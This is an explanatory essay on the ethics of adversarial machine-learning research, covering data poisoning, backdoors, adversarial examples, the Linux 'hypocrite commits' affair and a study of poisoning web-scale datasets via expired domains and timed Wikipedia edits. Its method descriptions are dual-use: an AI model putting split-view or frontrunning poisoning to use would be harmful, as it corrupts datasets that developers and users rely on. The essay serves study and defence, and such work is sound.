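# Ethical questions raised by data poisoning and adversarial attacks in machine-learning research

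## What this research involves and the ethical terms used to judge it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Researchers try to make a model fail by corrupting the data it learns from, altering the inputs it receives, or planting false text in the sources it searches. The people who run these systems need the findings to protect them, but publishing the findings can also help attackers do harm. The experiments themselves can harm people who never agreed to take part.

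### Four kinds of attack

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Data poisoning means changing or planting training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. If someone adds a batch of spam marked "legitimate", the filter will start letting similar messages through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a subtler version from early research. The planted messages were correctly labelled as spam but also contained long runs of words common in ordinary mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages.

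A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images for an image classifier and changed those images' labels. The classifier then gave the false label to any later picture with the patch. Because the model behaves normally on other inputs, an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor. Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning data, though someone with access to the model's design or training can insert one directly.

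An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The model itself is unchanged. Carlini and Wagner altered sound recordings so that speech-recognition software transcribed them as any sentence the attacker chose, even though they closely resembled the originals. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else.

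Retrieval contamination is a newer technique that plants false text where a chatbot will find it when searching for material to answer a question. It does not change the chatbot's training. For example, someone might put up a web page with the wrong opening hours for a rival's shop, and a chatbot might repeat those hours to a customer. Taking the page down removes the false text, whereas a poisoned model keeps what it has learned until somebody retrains or repairs it. Retrieval contamination can also lead to poisoning if a developer later collects the same page as training data.

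### Why defenders build attacks

Researchers can't tell whether a defence works until someone capable has tried hard to break it. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence.

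Tests of defences are still often weak. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, reports that developers tested over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small, simple images, and almost never against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The reviewers then ran 15 defences against five attacks. Selected defences did much worse on harder images and against stealthier, adaptive attacks than their developers had claimed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini models read, similarly criticises academic tests, many of which use fixed attacks and so miss what a resourceful adversary would do after studying the defence.

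A defence can make a model perform worse. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers poisoning that is designed to avoid detection and targets models that predict a number, such as a price. The simulated attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim had chosen. Some defended models still performed worse than a model with no defence.

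Developers also use attacks to build defences. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. The stronger the attack they use, the more the model can resist afterwards, though it usually becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

These are good reasons to invent attacks and test them, but much weaker reasons to test them on systems that other people rely on or to release finished attack code to everyone, because a defender can often test on a private copy. There is also no guarantee that a defence will follow. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs, "notoriously challenging to defend against". A paper on such an attack may reach attackers well before anyone has a remedy.

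### Harm from doing the research and harm from publishing it

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* that both conducting and publishing security research can cause harm. The two risks need separate treatment because a precaution against one may not reduce the other.

Harm from doing the research depends mostly on whether the experiment is a closed test or runs on a live system. A closed test uses copies that the researchers control and no outsider uses. A live system is a service, dataset or project that people outside the research are using. USENIX, the association behind one of the main security conferences, warns in its 2025 ethics guidelines that tests on live services can use up the operator's computing time and staff effort, corrupt the system, or disturb its other users. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security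 Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes an imaginary case in which researchers scanning the Internet accidentally crash insulin pump machines in hospitals, where the patients were not participants in the research.

Publishing research causes harm only if someone else decides to misuse it. A paper may describe a new attack, and its authors may also release artefacts, meaning the code, data and models behind the results. A poisoning method that a team develops entirely in a closed test harms no one during testing, but publishing it may save an attacker months of work, and the team cannot take it back once others have copies. A careless experiment on a live system, by contrast, does damage whether or not anyone writes it up.

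Researchers increasingly organise these questions with a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the research or its publication could affect, along with the harms, benefits and safeguards for each. Davis and colleagues' list includes study participants, software maintainers, end users, the broader public and the research team. It also includes adversaries, because researchers need to predict their behaviour, even though nobody wants to serve their interests. Davis and colleagues class adversaries as indirect stakeholders in their general list but as direct ones in a worked example about a bug-finding tool. The inconsistency is understandable, because it is hard to say how far researchers are responsible for what an attacker does with their published tool.

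### Dual use, misuse and disclosure

A result or tool is dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Misuse is the harmful use. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of research on attacking and defending language software, gives the example of remote desktop programs. Support staff use them to repair a distant computer, and intruders use the same programs to keep access to a network they have broken into. Almost every attack paper is dual use in this sense, so an ethical judgement depends on how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and how much the publication adds to what attackers could already do.

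For ordinary software, the well-established way to handle dangerous findings is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw and giving them time before making it public. As Lent and colleagues describe it, the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, often on an agreed timetable, and the vendor works on a fix. The vendor, the researcher or both then publish the flaw with advice on removing it or limiting the damage. Many authors still use the older name "responsible disclosure", which, as Kohno and colleagues note, builds in one side's view of responsible behaviour.

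Both waiting and publishing carry risks. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw to the responsible party as soon as they discover it, because an attacker may find it independently while they wait. Publication gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 count by the security company Rapid7, in which attackers exploited more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. If the vendor no longer exists, a researcher may go to a computer emergency response team, which handles such reports in confidence. If the flaw affects many vendors, a public agency such as CISA in the United States can coordinate. This process assumes that someone can ship a fix, which is one reason it suits trained models poorly.

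### The Menlo principles

Security researchers usually turn to *The Menlo Report* (2012) for ethical guidance. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally wrote it with a working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department published a first version in December 2011, and Dittrich and Kenneally amended it in August 2012 after public comment. They took three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the American statement of ethics for biomedical and behavioural research, and added a fourth.

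- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and those who cannot decide for themselves get protection. Researchers also owe respect to people whom the work affects even though they are not its targets.
- Beneficence: researchers avoid doing harm, assess risks and benefits systematically, and try to make the probable benefits as large and the probable harms as small as they can.
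- Justice: the selection of subjects is fair, and no group carries an undue share of the burdens or misses its share of the benefits.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check what the law requires, are open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

In attack research, some of these principles conflict. Under beneficence, Dittrich and Kenneally ask researchers to consider how malicious actors might use published results, and whether that harm could outweigh the benefit. Under the fourth principle, they ask for openness about methods and results, which also helps malicious readers. Their answer is to release material responsibly, in line with the balance of risks and benefits, which leaves researchers to judge that balance. They reject both refusing all risk, which would prevent useful work, and ignoring risk, which would endanger people.

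The report's standing is now a little uncertain. The department has marked it as archived and offered no replacement, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. They reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that only 36 named the report, but 251 discussed considerations that match its principles, whether or not they named it.

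### When outcomes and rights disagree

The Menlo principles draw on two older ways of reasoning. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes and prefers whatever does the most good on balance. A deontologist asks what duties people owe one another and what rights each person has, and will not violate one person's rights to get a better overall outcome. The two usually agree, but Kohno and colleagues constructed cases in which they disagree.

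In one hypothetical case, researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. By stipulation, no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, and security experts would learn nothing new from it. The researchers must either tell everyone about the flaw or tell no one.

If the choice is judged by its outcomes, the researchers should keep silent. Some patients who hear of the flaw will have the implant removed or refuse to get one, and lose years of life. Others will keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. The researchers should disclose the flaw if the choice is judged by rights, because patients have a right to informed consent about what is in their bodies, and silence takes the decision away from them. On this view, disclosure is right even if most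 patients would have preferred not to know.

Rights can also count against speaking out or continuing research. In another of the cases, thieves have leaked the records of a company whose AI system matches applicants to jobs. A research team could use the records to test the system for bias and vulnerability to manipulation, but the applicants want every copy deleted. A consequentialist would study the data for the sake of the many future applicants, while a deontologist would leave it alone.

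Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are drawn from reality but are not realistic. The implant case is clear-cut largely because it assumes there is no chance of an attack. If disclosure led to attacks on patients' devices, a deontologist would have to consider those patients' rights too, and the argument for disclosure would be less clear. Researchers who publish real attacks nearly always face this uncertainty, because they do not know whether attackers already have the idea or how soon they would think of it. Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing an ethical framework because it supports a decision already made.

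### What an institutional review board covers

Most people would expect the institutional review board (IRB) at an American university to settle such questions. The IRB approves research on human subjects, and federal rules require its approval when the government funds that research. The rules, which Dittrich and Kenneally quoted in 2012, define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data, through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information.

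Much attack research involves no human subjects. A team can poison its own copy of a public image dataset and train a model on it without interacting with anyone or collecting private information, though the resulting method may be dangerous. Of the 1,154 papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined, 116 involved human subjects. Of the others, only 52 mentioned approval by a review board.

The boundary is less clear for live systems. Dittrich and Kenneally note that "intervention" includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research, which could extend to their computer or home appliances. They prefer to ask whether a project could harm people rather than whether it has human subjects. They also found that computing researchers often do not know about the review requirement, or assume it does not apply to them, and never contact their review board.

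A board that does review the project may not help much. Kohno and colleagues observe that IRBs can often judge only how a study treats its direct subjects, which leaves out the harm done if a stranger later uses the published method against someone else. Many boards also lack members who understand computer security, and Dittrich and Kenneally worry that these boards may wrongly exempt a risky study from review. Researchers in other countries may have no equivalent board to ask. USENIX tells authors that they must still think about ethics themselves even if an IRB has approved their study, and several security conferences now have research ethics committees that examine papers reviewers have questioned.

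## Faulty patches sent to the Linux kernel without consent

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether faulty code could get past the developers who check changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Wu and Lu sent the code under false names, and the developers did not know they were part of an experiment.

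The study did not involve machine learning, but it raises the same questions as data poisoning because shared software projects and shared training datasets have a similar weakness. Both can take contributions from strangers, which a few busy people check before many others copy the result on trust. Anyone who wants to test those checks has to decide whether to do it on the real project and whose permission to get.

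### The study and its acceptance

Anyone can propose a change to the kernel by emailing a patch, a file that lists the lines to add or remove. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, reads the patch and accepts or rejects it. An accepted patch becomes a commit, an entry in the project's permanent history.

Wu and Lu used the term "hypocrite commits" for patches that appear to fix a small fault but introduce a more serious one. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, they described sending three to the kernel developers from a random Gmail account and asking for feedback. They explained their safety procedure more fully in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020). Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the hidden fault, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch,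 and supply a correct one.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting. According to a later statement by the programme committee, which selects papers, four reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up (IEEE S&P, 2021).

Objections began in November 2020, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. On 1 December, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists sent the conference a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They complained that Wu and Lu had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of IRB approval, and asked the committee to reconsider.

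Some months after the experiment ended, the conference's chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their IRB. The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so it had no jurisdiction, and the conference committee kept the paper in the programme. In their FAQ, Wu and Lu apologised for wasting maintainers' time and said they should have gone to the IRB first, but maintained that the experiment had been safe.

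### A separate patch triggers the ban

The dispute resumed over a patch unrelated to the study. On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another researcher at Minnesota, sent the kernel developers a faulty change to some file-sharing code. Edge (2021) recounts in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that one developer questioned it and another rejected it. Pakki said the patch came from a new bug-finding program he had written, whose "sensitivity is obviously not great".

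Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, did not believe him. On 20 April he accused the University of Minnesota group of sending invalid patches on purpose, and told maintainers to reject any patch from the university's email addresses by default. He also prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier changes, and set aside 68 more for manual review.

Kroah-Hartman was wrong about the April patch. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, which represents kernel developers, said on 22 April that the recent patches seemed to have been sent in good faith, according to an article from the news site LWN quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. But his suspicion was reasonable at the time, because a group that had admitted sending faulty code under false names was sending more faulty code, and he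 had no quick way to tell a clumsy patch from a malicious one.

The university's computer science department suspended the research on 21 April. Two days later the Linux Foundation asked the university to identify all the deliberately faulty code and withdraw the paper. Wu, Lu and Pakki apologised in an open letter on 24 April, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the programme committee could hold a planned vote on retracting it. On 6 May the committee announced that the study had not followed the principles of the Menlo Report.

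Meanwhile, kernel developers were rechecking the university's past work. The advisory board published its report on 5 May. Of 435 commits, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed another 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or, in one case, had an author who wanted the commit removed. About 15% of the commits were wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the faulty commits as honest mistakes from earlier bug-finding projects.

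Kees Cook of the advisory board thanked the researchers for a further apology on 9 May, but relations stayed poor. In slides for a 2024 talk, *Trust and the Linux development model*, Kroah-Hartman says that he and Cook refused a Minnesota professor's request in November 2021 to resume sending patches. Patches began arriving the next month anyway, and developers found them incorrect. He also says the university admitted in February 2022 that it had never given its researchers the training it had promised.

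### How many patches, and whether a faulty one got in

Wu and Lu referred to three patches, the university to four, and the programme committee to five, mainly because they were counting different things. The advisory board's report, part of which Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list, lists five emails sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. One contained a genuine fix that the researchers accidentally sent from the wrong account. The other four belonged to the study, but one turned out to be harmless, which leaves three faulty patches. The table follows Kroah-Hartman's summary of the board's findings.

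| Patch | What the researchers intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To plant a fault while adding an error message | The change was valid. Developers accepted it, then removed it because of the false name. |
| 2 | To plant a fault | The maintainer rejected it at once. |
| 3 | To plant a fault | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but got no reply. |
| 4 | To plant a fault | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions. The sender apologised. |
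| 5 | To fix a real bug | Developers ignored it because the author's name was invalid. |

Only one patch from the study entered the kernel, and it was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code. The university's statement that all four patches "were stopped before making it past the review stage" is therefore not quite right. Some early reports that planted bugs had reached users seem to have confused the study's patches with faulty patches that others at the university had submitted in good faith, some of which were in released kernels.

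Some disagreement remains about why the three faulty patches failed. Kroah-Hartman says that maintainers caught them all. The programme committee, which examined the researchers' own disclosures, found that the reasons for rejection were not necessarily related to the planted bugs. A developer may reject a patch for one mistake and miss another. The researchers accused one reviewer of missing a fault, but the reviewer, posting on LWN as error27 (2021), disputes that it was a fault.

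### Consent and the IRB's decision

Most critics objected first to the lack of consent. Wheeler (2021) wrote to a security mailing list that the researchers had experimented on people without asking them and before consulting their IRB. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the December letter, argued in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that any harm from an experiment without consent, including wasted time, is unethical.

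Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals. They collected no personal information and wrote to the kernel community rather than to particular people. The IRB's decision supported them and has some basis in the federal definition of a human subject, since data on whether a review system works are arguably not about any one reviewer.

But the review system consists of people reading emails, and the researchers' results depended on their replies. Wu and Lu also said that the study blamed no maintainer, which is hard to reconcile with error27's complaint that they blamed the reviewer for missing a bug.

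The IRB's decision is weak evidence that the study was ethical. The board made it after the experiment, when it could no longer change the design, and the programme committee later admitted that it had been wrong to let the researchers seek a ruling so late. The committee also found that they had given the board too little detail. Even a well-informed board would have been answering a narrower question than whether the study was ethical. The committee could not agree on whether this was human-subjects research, but it had "no doubt" that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people the study affected.

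Several critics overstated the wrong by invoking the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. As one LWN reader pointed out, a bad patch is not comparable to drugging someone without their knowledge. The wrong was less serious, but the researchers still should have asked for consent or had an independent body decide whether they could do without it.

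### Deception and the cost to maintainers

The false names made the deception worse. Kernel contributors agree to a legal document certifying that they have the right to submit their code, and Kroah-Hartman points out that the researchers did so under fake identities. Maintainers also put effort into helping newcomers who did not exist. Wu and Lu said they used a random account to make the maintainers involved harder to trace. But the account also hid the researchers, and they could have protected the maintainers' privacy by leaving names out of the paper. The programme committee also criticised them for not debriefing the participants by explaining the deception afterwards.

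Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time, but said they had kept each patch under five lines and fixed three real bugs. If lost time had been the only harm, it would have been small, because a few maintainers read a few short patches and they read many bad ones every week.

The loss of trust did far more harm. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes Kroah-Hartman thanking the more than 80 developers who helped recheck the university's code. Edge quotes kernel developer Guenter Roeck as saying the affair had made him "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes" from strangers, a reluctance that could hurt honest newcomers for years.

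Kernel maintainers share the blame for this with Wu and Lu. The re-review was so large partly because Kroah-Hartman wrongly took the April patch for another attack. The ban applied to everyone at the university but did little for security, since the faulty patches had come from Gmail addresses. On 29 April, a week after the advisory board had acknowledged good faith, a message accompanying the removals still described the university's commits as "bad faith" submissions. Machek asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology too. In the discussion that followed, Cook agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal".

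The developers' effort also led them to find and fix dozens of real bugs, but they had not chosen to spend their time that way. Researchers who deceive a community should expect it to doubt their other work and spend time checking it, even if they cannot predict how much time.

### Risk to users

Wu and Lu's main defence was that no user was ever in danger. Their procedure was to withdraw each faulty patch before anyone merged it, and they wrote that in all three cases the maintainers had confirmed they would not proceed with the patch.

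Patch 1 casts doubt on the researchers' safeguard. The first of the paper's three cases, a change that prints an error message, matches the patch that developers accepted. Kroah-Hartman says the researchers still described it as faulty in their paper. If they believed it was faulty when developers accepted it, their safeguard had failed, and users were safe only because the planted fault did not work. The programme committee called the paper's description of the experiment ambiguous and in some places misleading.

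The procedure was fragile because it depended on a busy maintainer reading a second email before acting on the first. Linderud and Torres-Arias also warned in their letter that automated systems, which copy changes from the main kernel into other versions, might copy a faulty commit without the later fix. This did not happen, and there is no evidence that the study harmed any user. But the researchers did not control the systems that could have spread a mistake. The same mistake would have affected nobody if it had been made on a private copy of the kernel.

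### Whether the study revealed a real weakness

Wu and Lu argued that users have a right to know about the risks in open-source software, and that exposing this risk would encourage people to build better checks. They were right that the weakness exists. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects, and say that only luck and manual review stopped them. Kroah-Hartman concluded from the Minnesota case that "Our development model works!", but added on the same slide that "We got lucky".

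However, the experiment on live maintainers added very little to this argument. It involved only a few patches, and no faulty patch entered the kernel. The programme committee, which had initially rated the paper highly, decided that the experiments did not provide convincing evidence for its main claims.

The study's better evidence came from a part that deceived nobody. Wu and Lu collected 138 past vulnerabilities that well-meaning contributors had introduced through small patches. They also used public records from 2015 to 2020 to estimate how often maintainers catch a common type of memory bug. Among all known bugs of this type, including those found after review, the catch rate was 56.6% for a baseline group and as low as 19.4% for bugs that are hard to spot. The true rates are probably lower, because some missed bugs are still undiscovered. The figures show that review misses many serious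 faults, though they concern accidents, and a deliberate attacker might do better or worse.

Researchers can learn a lot about this problem by studying existing projects. *Attributing Open Source Contributions Is Critical but Difficult* (2025) covers 50,328 important projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and reports that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them. Three or four emails to kernel maintainers could not have supported such a broad conclusion.

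Wu and Lu called for better tools to test patches and more support for overworked maintainers, which are sensible remedies that they could have proposed without a live experiment. They also suggested that contributors promise not to introduce bugs intentionally, but this would not deter an attacker who is already lying about their identity.

### Would permission from project leaders have been enough?

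In their April apology, reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, the researchers said they had not asked for permission because maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. They conceded that it was a mistake not to find some way to consult the community. They had told kernel developers in general terms that malicious contributors could introduce bugs, and had reported their findings before submitting the paper, but neither amounts to asking permission for an experiment.

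An LWN reader compared the kernel study to the fake phishing emails that companies send staff to see who clicks on them, since employees do not individually agree to each test. Another reader replied that someone senior authorises these tests, and that employees have probably accepted monitoring as a condition of their job.

Wu and Lu could have arranged the first of these safeguards by showing the patches to two or three senior kernel developers before sending them to maintainers who knew nothing about the plan. As long as the senior developers kept quiet and did not review the patches themselves, the maintainers would have behaved as usual and the experiment would still have worked. The senior developers could have blocked any faulty patch that a maintainer accepted, and might have noticed that patch 1 was harmless. They could also have told the other developers afterwards exactly which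 patches were part of the test, which would probably have prevented much of the suspicion in April. If the senior developers had refused, Wu and Lu would have learned that the project did not want to be tested this way.

This would have addressed most of the risk to users and some of the damage to trust, but the maintainers would not have consented. Senior kernel developers do not employ the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers or work for other companies, and cannot agree to an experiment on their behalf. The maintainers would still have been deceived and lost time. Mayrhofer allows research without consent in rare cases, when asking for consent would defeat a purpose of overriding public interest and an independent committee closely supervises the research. On that view, the researchers needed a full ethics review in advance as well as the leaders' permission, and the exception would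 have been hard to justify for a test with so few patches.

The kernel project has since adopted a stricter rule. Researchers may study public data freely, but developers must opt in to active research on their behaviour, so a leader's approval is no longer enough. This makes experiments less realistic, because volunteers know that someone may test them. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking maintainers to accept occasional unannounced tests over a year, among many ordinary patches. The volunteers would probably still be more careful than usual, so if planted faults got past them, that would be stronger evidence of a weakness than the Minnesota study produced.

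The programme committee suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it thought would have had equal or greater scientific value. Nobody has shown that reviewers behave the same way when no real users depend on them. But in a simulation, the researchers could have tested many reviewers on many patches whose faults they had confirmed beforehand, and a mistake like patch 1 would have invalidated only one data point.

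## Measuring how web-scale training data could be poisoned

In August 2022, researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and two other companies began buying expired web domains that had once hosted images for popular training datasets. When people downloaded those datasets, their computers requested the missing images from the researchers' server. The researchers could have sent back any picture, but they sent an error message and counted the requests.

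Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used these requests to measure a weakness in live datasets without exploiting it. Earlier work had shown that a tiny amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour, but had mostly ignored how an attacker would get that data into a real dataset. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Carlini (2023) complained that about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning had produced almost no "real" attacks.

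### Lists of links and timed snapshots

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images themselves. Size is one reason maintainers don't distribute copies, since the roughly five billion images listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are other reasons.

People only lease web domains, usually a year at a time. If they stop paying, someone else can take over the domain and decide what appears at every address on it, while the dataset's list of addresses and captions stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. It affects only those who download the images after the domain changes owners.

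The other weakness concerns sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors there usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on official snapshots because Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia took these snapshots twice a month and copied the articles in a predictable order. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a false edit shortly before an article is copied, so the snapshot may preserve it permanently even if editors soon correct the live page.

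### How much an attacker could have controlled

Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets. Three were older collections of celebrity faces, and the other seven paired images with captions. The researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired if all its lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale.

The table gives the results from the final, 2024 version of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* for an attacker with $1,000, at July 2023 prices. The last two columns are minimum figures.

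| Dataset | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
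| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

These shares are small, but earlier poisoning attacks had often needed only 0.01% of the data. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled that much of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The first version of the study assumed a budget of $10,000, but this bought only about twice the share that $1,000 did, at most.

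Older datasets had a larger share of expired domains, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had expired while the images were being collected, which took nearly a year.

Carlini and colleagues also ran a closed test of whether so little data could matter. They trained an image-recognition model on their own copy of LAION-400M, after replacing some images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. They tried to make the model mislabel ten pictures, and to make a safety filter block ten harmless ones as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. For each picture they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model mislabeled six of its ten pictures, and the filter blocked nine of the ten harmless ones. With one model and ten pictures per test, these success rates are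 rough, but they show that this kind of poisoning can work.

### What the purchased domains recorded

A weakness in an old list matters only if people still download the images. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. According to Carlini's abstract for another talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, these domains gave them control of about 0.01% of each dataset.

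The server received about 15 million requests a month, including some from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors. To filter these out, the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including some from each domain, and if at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

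By this test, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. The true number is probably higher, because the test doesn't count anyone who spread a download over several machines or who wanted only part of a dataset, which was common for the largest ones. But the researchers did not know who these people were or whether they trained anything.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M they found one suspicious domain, but its buyer was a speculator who was showing advertisements instead of the images. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand LAION-400M domains. This is fairly weak evidence that no one had attacked that dataset, because about 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed since its release. A careful attacker could have been hard to spot among so many harmless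 changes.

### The Wikipedia estimate

Carlini and colleagues used only public records to study Wikipedia. They could usually predict when a snapshot would capture a given article to within about 30 minutes, based on the timing of past snapshots. They then examined 18 months of edits and found that editors took more than an hour to undo about 32% of the bad edits they reversed. They combined these findings to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

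The 6.5% figure assumes one malicious edit to every article, timed as well as possible, and gives the share of those edits that would reach the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through, about one in fifteen. An attacker who cared about one article could also try repeatedly. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, states without these qualifications that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

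Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed to poisoning. Of 35 non-English editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for one was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

### Precautions

The study touched live systems, so the researchers took several steps to avoid harming the people who used them:

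- Their server answered every request for an image with "not found". A downloader would also have received nothing if the domain had stayed expired, and the researchers tested that the usual download programs would skip the image.
- They recorded the time of each request, the address requested, technical details that the downloader's software sent, and a scrambled form of the downloader's internet address. They promised to delete these records after the study.
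- The home page of each domain explained that it was part of a research project, gave a contact address, and offered to return the domain to its previous owner. Nobody wrote.
- They limited how fast they looked up domains, and bought only the six they needed for each dataset.
- They made no edits to Wikipedia. Planting bad edits would have given a more accurate measure of how fast editors respond, but they considered it unethical because it could harm the editors' community.
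- They did not plant pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training, although they knew that the owner of an expired domain could do so.
- They told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness and suggested a fix. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the problem before the paper came out.

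ETH Zurich's IRB classed the study as "exempt", meaning it did not need full review. Google has no IRB, but its specialists in ethics, human-subjects research, law, privacy and security reviewed the plan. This review was broader than the IRB's in the Minnesota case.

Some of these precautions protected people less than they seemed to. The notice invited people to opt out, but download programs request images directly and never open a home page, so hardly anyone in the study can have seen it. The notice also described the project as a study of how datasets change over time, without mentioning poisoning. Leaving that out was reasonable while the weakness was still open, but even someone who read the notice would not have known the full purpose. Scrambling internet addresses also gives only limited privacy, because someone with the records might be able to scramble every possible address and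 look for matches.

Still, the intrusion was slight. Nobody had to read a faulty patch or clean up afterwards, and the records concerned automated downloads of public images. The researchers needed some live data because they could measure how often people still used these lists only from real requests. While they held the domains, nobody else could use them for an attack, but the notice said they would let the domains expire again when the study ended.

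### Fixes and their drawbacks

For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommended checksums, which are short codes computed from files. Even a small change to a file changes its checksum. The maintainer publishes a checksum for each image, and the user's download program discards any image whose checksum does not match.

By the time the first version of the paper appeared in February 2023, six of the ten datasets had added checksums: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, and the three LAION lists with over a billion images each. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that apparently made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Coordinated disclosure produced these changes unusually quickly, but the checks protect only people who turn them on. FaceScrub and PubFig already had checksums, although only one of the six most popular download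 scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked them.

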